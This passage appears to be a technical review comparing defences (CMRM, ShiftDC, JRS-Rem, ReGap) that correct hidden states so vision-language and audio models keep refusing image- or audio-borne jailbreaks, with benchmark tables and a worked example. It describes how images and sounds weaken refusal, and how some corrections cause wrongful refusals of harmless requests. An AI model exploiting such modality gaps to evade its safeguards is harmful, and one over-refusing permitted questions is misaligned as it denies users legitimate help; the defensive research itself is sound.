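This undoes what the blank image did, but keeps the further change of (−1, 1) that the real picture caused.

ShiftDC removes the part of the shift that lies along its safety direction, which runs from harmful to harmless. If that direction is (−1, 0), the shift has a component of 3 along it:

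$$(1, 6) - 3\,(-1, 0) = (4, 6)$$

The refusal coordinate returns to its text-only value and all the drift remains.

JRS-Rem uses a direction from refused to answered harmful requests. Here it is (−0.6, 0.8), as it might be if answered requests had drifted further as well as losing refusal. The component of the shift along it is $(-3)(-0.6) + 6(0.8) = 6.6$. That is 98% of the shift's length, far above the method's threshold of 0.2, so the correction applies:

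$$(1, 6) - 6.6\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (4.96, 0.72)$$

The request ends up with more refusal than it had as plain text, because removing drift along a tilted direction also adds refusal.

ReGap (drift correction) first takes the refusal component out of the average displacement. If that displacement is also (−3, 6), the drift direction is (0, 6), and removing half of it gives

$$(1, 6) - 0.5\,(0, 6) = (1, 3)$$

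The refusal coordinate is still 1, so this method depends on later layers to restore refusal once the state has drifted less.

| Method | What it treats as the fault | Corrected state |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Whatever a blank image does | (3, 1) |
| ShiftDC | Movement from harmful to harmless | (4, 6) |
| JRS-Rem | Movement from refused to answered | (4.96, 0.72) |
| ReGap (drift correction) | Movement unrelated to refusal | (1, 3) |

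The same example can show which methods might cause wrongful refusals. Suppose an image moves a harmless question by (0, 6), which is pure drift. ShiftDC would change nothing. The shift has a component of 4.8 along JRS-Rem's direction, and removing it would add 2.88 units of refusal. CMRM would add 2 units if a blank image affected this question in the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wei and colleagues found almost no shift along the jailbreak direction for harmless requests, so JRS-Rem should rarely make this mistake in that model.

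### CMRM on HADES and FigStep

When Yang and colleagues tested REGAP (pretraining), they also ran CMRM on the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, alone and combined with REGAP. The table shows unsafe rates in per cent.

| Test | No defence | CMRM | CMRM with REGAP (pretraining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, photographs ("Toxic") | 68.3 | 53.1 | 46.1 |
| HADES, adversarial images | 59.1 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| HADES, generated pictures | 68.1 | 59.7 | 53.4 |
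| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 31.4 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench, typographic | 30.4 | 32.8 | 21.5 |
| MM-SafetyBench, combined | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 |
| FigStep | 59.0 | 62.8 | 60.8 |

CMRM helped on HADES, where the text states the harm, but did almost nothing or made things worse where the harm was in the picture. This fits its design, since moving a state towards plain text is of little use if that text is harmless.

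Even on HADES, CMRM helped much less than in its developers' test on VLSafe, where it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to between 3% and 6%. VLSafe's pictures are harmless, while those in HADES show harmful content. Li and colleagues found that a blank image accounted for 28 of the 42 points that harmful photographs added to LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate. If CMRM removed only the blank image's effect, about 40% of the answers would still be unsafe. The measured rate was 53.1%, so the vector probably did not remove even all of that effect.

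REGAP (pretraining) and the method combined with it are both meant to reduce the same gap. Separately they lowered the average unsafe rate by 5.2 and 5.6 points, and together by 9.9, nearly the sum. If each fully fixed the same problem, their effects would overlap much more. Either the methods act on different things, or each removes only a small part of the problem.

### CMRM and ShiftDC against JRS-Rem

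Wei and colleagues compared JRS-Rem with both earlier methods, and with ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on images that combine a picture with harmful words:

| Test | No defence | CMRM | ShiftDC | ECSO | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, explicit | 84.9 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 31.6 | 12.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, explicit | 81.4 | 48.7 | 45.7 | 23.1 | 11.7 |
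| RedTeam2K, explicit | 49.8 | 51.0 | 42.5 | 28.6 | 21.9 |
| HADES, implicit | 67.0 | 52.6 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 35.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, implicit | 67.2 | 30.1 | 38.3 | 26.8 | 19.1 |

Comparing ShiftDC with ECSO helps test whether images hide harm from the model. ShiftDC moves a request to the same position on its harmful-to-harmless axis as the captioned version. If that position decided whether the model refused, ShiftDC should do about as well as ECSO, which answers from the caption. On explicit HADES requests, however, 72.9% of attacks still succeeded with ShiftDC, compared with 31.6% with ECSO. This supports the view that the model can register the harm without refusing, although a badly tuned ShiftDC would produce the same result. On ShareGPT4V-7B, the two methods did perform about equally on explicit MM-SafetyBench requests, where 16.6% of attacks succeeded with ShiftDC and 17.3% with ECSO.

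CMRM's results varied even more between models. On implicit MM-SafetyBench requests it reduced ShareGPT4V-7B's rate from 62.3% to 11.2%, slightly better than JRS-Rem's 12.9%. On explicit HADES requests it raised InternVL-Chat-19B's rate from 31.7% to 36.8%.

Some of CMRM's low rates may come from broken answers. In this comparison, all three models with CMRM scored about as well on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, as a model that always answers "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 1,754.9 to 679.8, and the other two models ended at 701.5 and 639.7. MME has 14 parts and asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A model that always answered "yes" would get half the questions right but never both questions about an image, which is worth 50 points per part, or 700 in total.

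CMRM's developers reported losses of about 2 points on other benchmarks, so the two groups probably did not run the same correction. Wei and colleagues used the sample-level form but do not give its strength. The sign error in CMRM's published equations may also explain the difference. Wei and colleagues describe subtracting the image's shift, which is correct if they measured it from text to image but wrong if they copied the published definition of the vector.

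ShiftDC did much less damage. With it, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 2.1 points on MM-Vet and about 10% of its MME score, and InternVL-Chat-19B gained 1.7 points on MM-Vet.

JRS-Rem's own results still need independent confirmation. The other groups whose comparisons appear in this section did not test it.

### ShiftDC on models that accept audio

Guo and colleagues, who developed ReGap (drift correction), ran ShiftDC on the same three omni-modal models. All figures are percentages. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows accuracy on MMAU, the test of audio understanding.

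| Model | Omni-SafetyBench images | MM-SafetyBench | Omni-SafetyBench audio | MMAU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 → 53.0 | 76.8 → 46.3 | 56.6 → 1.0 | 66.0 → 3.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 → 70.7 | 69.8 → 57.6 | 57.6 → 2.2 | 76.2 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83.8 → 54.1 | 58.1 → 26.9 | 20.8 → 10.4 | 77.6 → 71.2 |

ReGap (drift correction) did better on Omni-SafetyBench images with every model, but its calibration requests came from that benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, ShiftDC did better with two of the three models. ReGap left MiniCPM-o-4.5 at 65.4% and Qwen3-Omni at 36.3%.

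Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse on MMAU to unstable or meaningless output, but wrongful refusals could also explain much of it. On AudioJailBench, where any answer other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, ShiftDC lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's attack success rate to 22.2%, so the model refused almost 78% of the inputs. If it refused harmless audio questions just as often and answered the rest as accurately as before, its MMAU score would be about 15%, and refusals would account for most, but not all, of the drop. Guo and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong MMAU answers were refusals, which would show how much of the drop they caused.

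These results are weak evidence about the original ShiftDC, which was designed for images. Guo and colleagues used their own refusal direction in place of ShiftDC's safety direction, and had to replace sounds with written descriptions to get a text-only reference. On MMMU-Pro, which has image questions, accuracy hardly changed on the two smaller models but fell from 50.0% to 40.4% on Qwen3-Omni.

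### An audit with equal-sized corrections

The most independent comparison is by Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They tested directions on LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, at three layers each. For every request $x$, they subtracted a direction $\hat{u}$ of length 1, scaled to the size of the shift that a harmless image causes:

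$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) - \|\Delta h(x)\|\,\hat{u}$$

Every direction thus changed the state by the same amount, and a random direction served as a control.

The directions they label "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like" are not the published methods. The first is a text-only refusal direction. The second is the average shift from jailbreak images minus the average shift from harmless ones. The direction closest to CMRM is their image-conditioning shift, the average effect of adding a harmless image. The table gives the average change in refusal rate over the 15 combinations of model and layer, using requests that the model had refused in plain text.

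| What they tested | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Average image shift | +21.9 |
| Text-only refusal direction | +17.1 |
| Jailbreak shift minus harmless shift | +25.9 |
| Written instruction to ignore the image | +26.7 |
| Random direction | −1.0 |

In a separate set of runs, the average image shift did significantly better than a random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%, while the random direction left it at 15.9%. This replicates the central idea of CMRM with a control that its developers did not run. (The average improvement over these runs was 41 points, nearly twice the figure in the table, and Yin and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

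The comparison with a text-only refusal direction is more demanding. That direction uses no information about images, yet on average it recovered more than three quarters as much refusal as subtracting an image's effect did. Much of the benefit of the subtraction could therefore come from a general push towards refusal.

The average image shift also had a positive cosine similarity with the direction from refusing to answering in all 15 combinations, with a mean of 0.35, compared with 0.45 in the invented example. A cosine of 0.35 means that only about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal axis, so the rest could include the kind of drift that Guo and colleagues remove. Because the researchers selected requests that the models refused in plain text, some movement towards answering was likely.

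The audit also partially supports CMRM's assumption that a meaningless image disturbs the state in the same way as a real one. Shifts from harmless and jailbreak images pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 everywhere and 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The support is only partial because the harmless images were not blank.

No direction was best for every model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the written instruction to ignore the image gave the best balance of safety and usefulness at all three layers. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same instruction had almost no effect, leaving refusals at 14.3%.

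### Why the same method gets different figures

The method of judging refusals can greatly change the measured effect of a correction. Yin and colleagues first looked for refusal phrases at the start of each answer, and found that models refused 11% to 32% of requests with images. When they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge instead, the refusal rate was 81% to 95%, because it also counted indirect refusals. The average improvement from removing the image shift fell from 41 points to 8. If the second judge was right, images had not weakened these models' refusals much.

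No two of the four groups used the same judging procedure. Yang and colleagues relied on one harmfulness classifier, Wei and colleagues on a majority of three methods, and Guo and colleagues on GPT-5-mini's verdict about whether the model refused. Guo and colleagues checked that judge against human annotators on 550 answers and found 95.8% agreement. (In the table that Yang and colleagues use to illustrate their classifier, a plain refusal carries the mark for a harmful answer, although the text says that one of the two examples was not flagged. This is probably a printing error.)

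The choice of requests explains another apparent conflict. In the paper that introduced ShiftDC, 10.3% of attacks with combined images succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Wei and colleagues found 38.3% on the implicit version of the same benchmark. But the lower figure covers only the eight categories of clear harm. In the other five, ShiftDC left the rate above 92%. The average over all 13 categories is therefore at least

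$$\frac{8 \times 10.3 + 5 \times 92}{13} \approx 41.7$$

which is close to the result from Wei and colleagues. On this benchmark they seem to have reproduced ShiftDC's performance quite well.

Refusals also depend on the wording of the text prompt. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that replacing the text of MM-SafetyBench requests with a neutral prompt reduced refusals in every model tested.

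The tests also differ in the base model and the version of the method they use. On implicit MM-SafetyBench requests with combined images, CMRM left the unsafe rate unchanged in the tests by Yang and colleagues but more than halved attack success in those by Wei and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used the LoRA version of LLaVA and a vector from a separate dataset, while Wei and colleagues used the ordinary version and a new vector for each request. Without a defense, the unsafe rate was 36.4% in Yang and colleagues' tests, and attack success was 67.2% in Wei and colleagues'.

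Calibration on HADES explains little of JRS-Rem's lead on that dataset. JRS-Rem's direction came from HADES, while ShiftDC's came from MM-SafetyBench, but JRS-Rem still lowered its rate on HADES to 13.2% when it used a direction estimated from MM-SafetyBench. ShiftDC may be more sensitive to its calibration data, but Wei and colleagues did not recalibrate it on HADES.

Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. Wei and colleagues chose JRS-Rem's threshold after measuring its effect on HADES and ScienceQA, which they also used for evaluation. They report no similar search for ShiftDC's layers or CMRM's strength, though both methods depend heavily on these settings. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) illustrates how much such settings can matter. With its method, the average attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B ranged from 8.3% to 36.6%, depending on how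 the researchers defined the refusal vector and whether they applied it at layer 14 or the last layer.

### Wrongful refusals

None of these comparisons measures how often a correction makes a model refuse harmless image requests that look or sound dangerous, such as a photograph of bleach with a question about how to store it. Guo and colleagues call for measuring false refusals.

Ordinary benchmarks give only indirect evidence. In the audit, subtracting the average image shift changed accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, by no more than the measurement noise for most combinations. But a question with four possible answers about an everyday picture is unlikely to prompt a refusal.

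Without its threshold, JRS-Rem corrects every image request that has moved at all towards being answered, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA falls from 64.0% to 59.3%. About 48% of those questions have images, so if the correction did not affect the others, accuracy on the image questions fell by about 10 points. At the chosen threshold of 0.2, accuracy did not fall. Wei and colleagues do not say whether the extra errors were refusals or wrong answers, but the threshold protects harmless requests that resemble ordinary school questions. It is unknown whether it also protects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

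### Extra computation

Corrections that use one stored vector add almost no time to generation. *Steering Away from Harm* (2024) measured 40.69 milliseconds per token on LLaVA-1.5 with a steering method of this kind and 40.68 without a defence. ECSO took 116.44 because it has to write a caption and answer again. The dataset-level form of CMRM should be about as fast as the steering method.

The other methods need extra information about each request. JRS-Rem and the sample-level form of CMRM each add two passes over the input, and ShiftDC also has to generate a caption.

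ReGap (drift correction) adds two partial passes over the input. Guo and colleagues found that the time per answer rose 26% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 3.25 to 4.11 seconds, and did not change on MiniCPM-o-4.5. On Qwen3-Omni it fell from 6.07 to 3.90 seconds, even though the model generated about 11% fewer tokens per second. The time probably fell because the model refused more often, and refusals are short.
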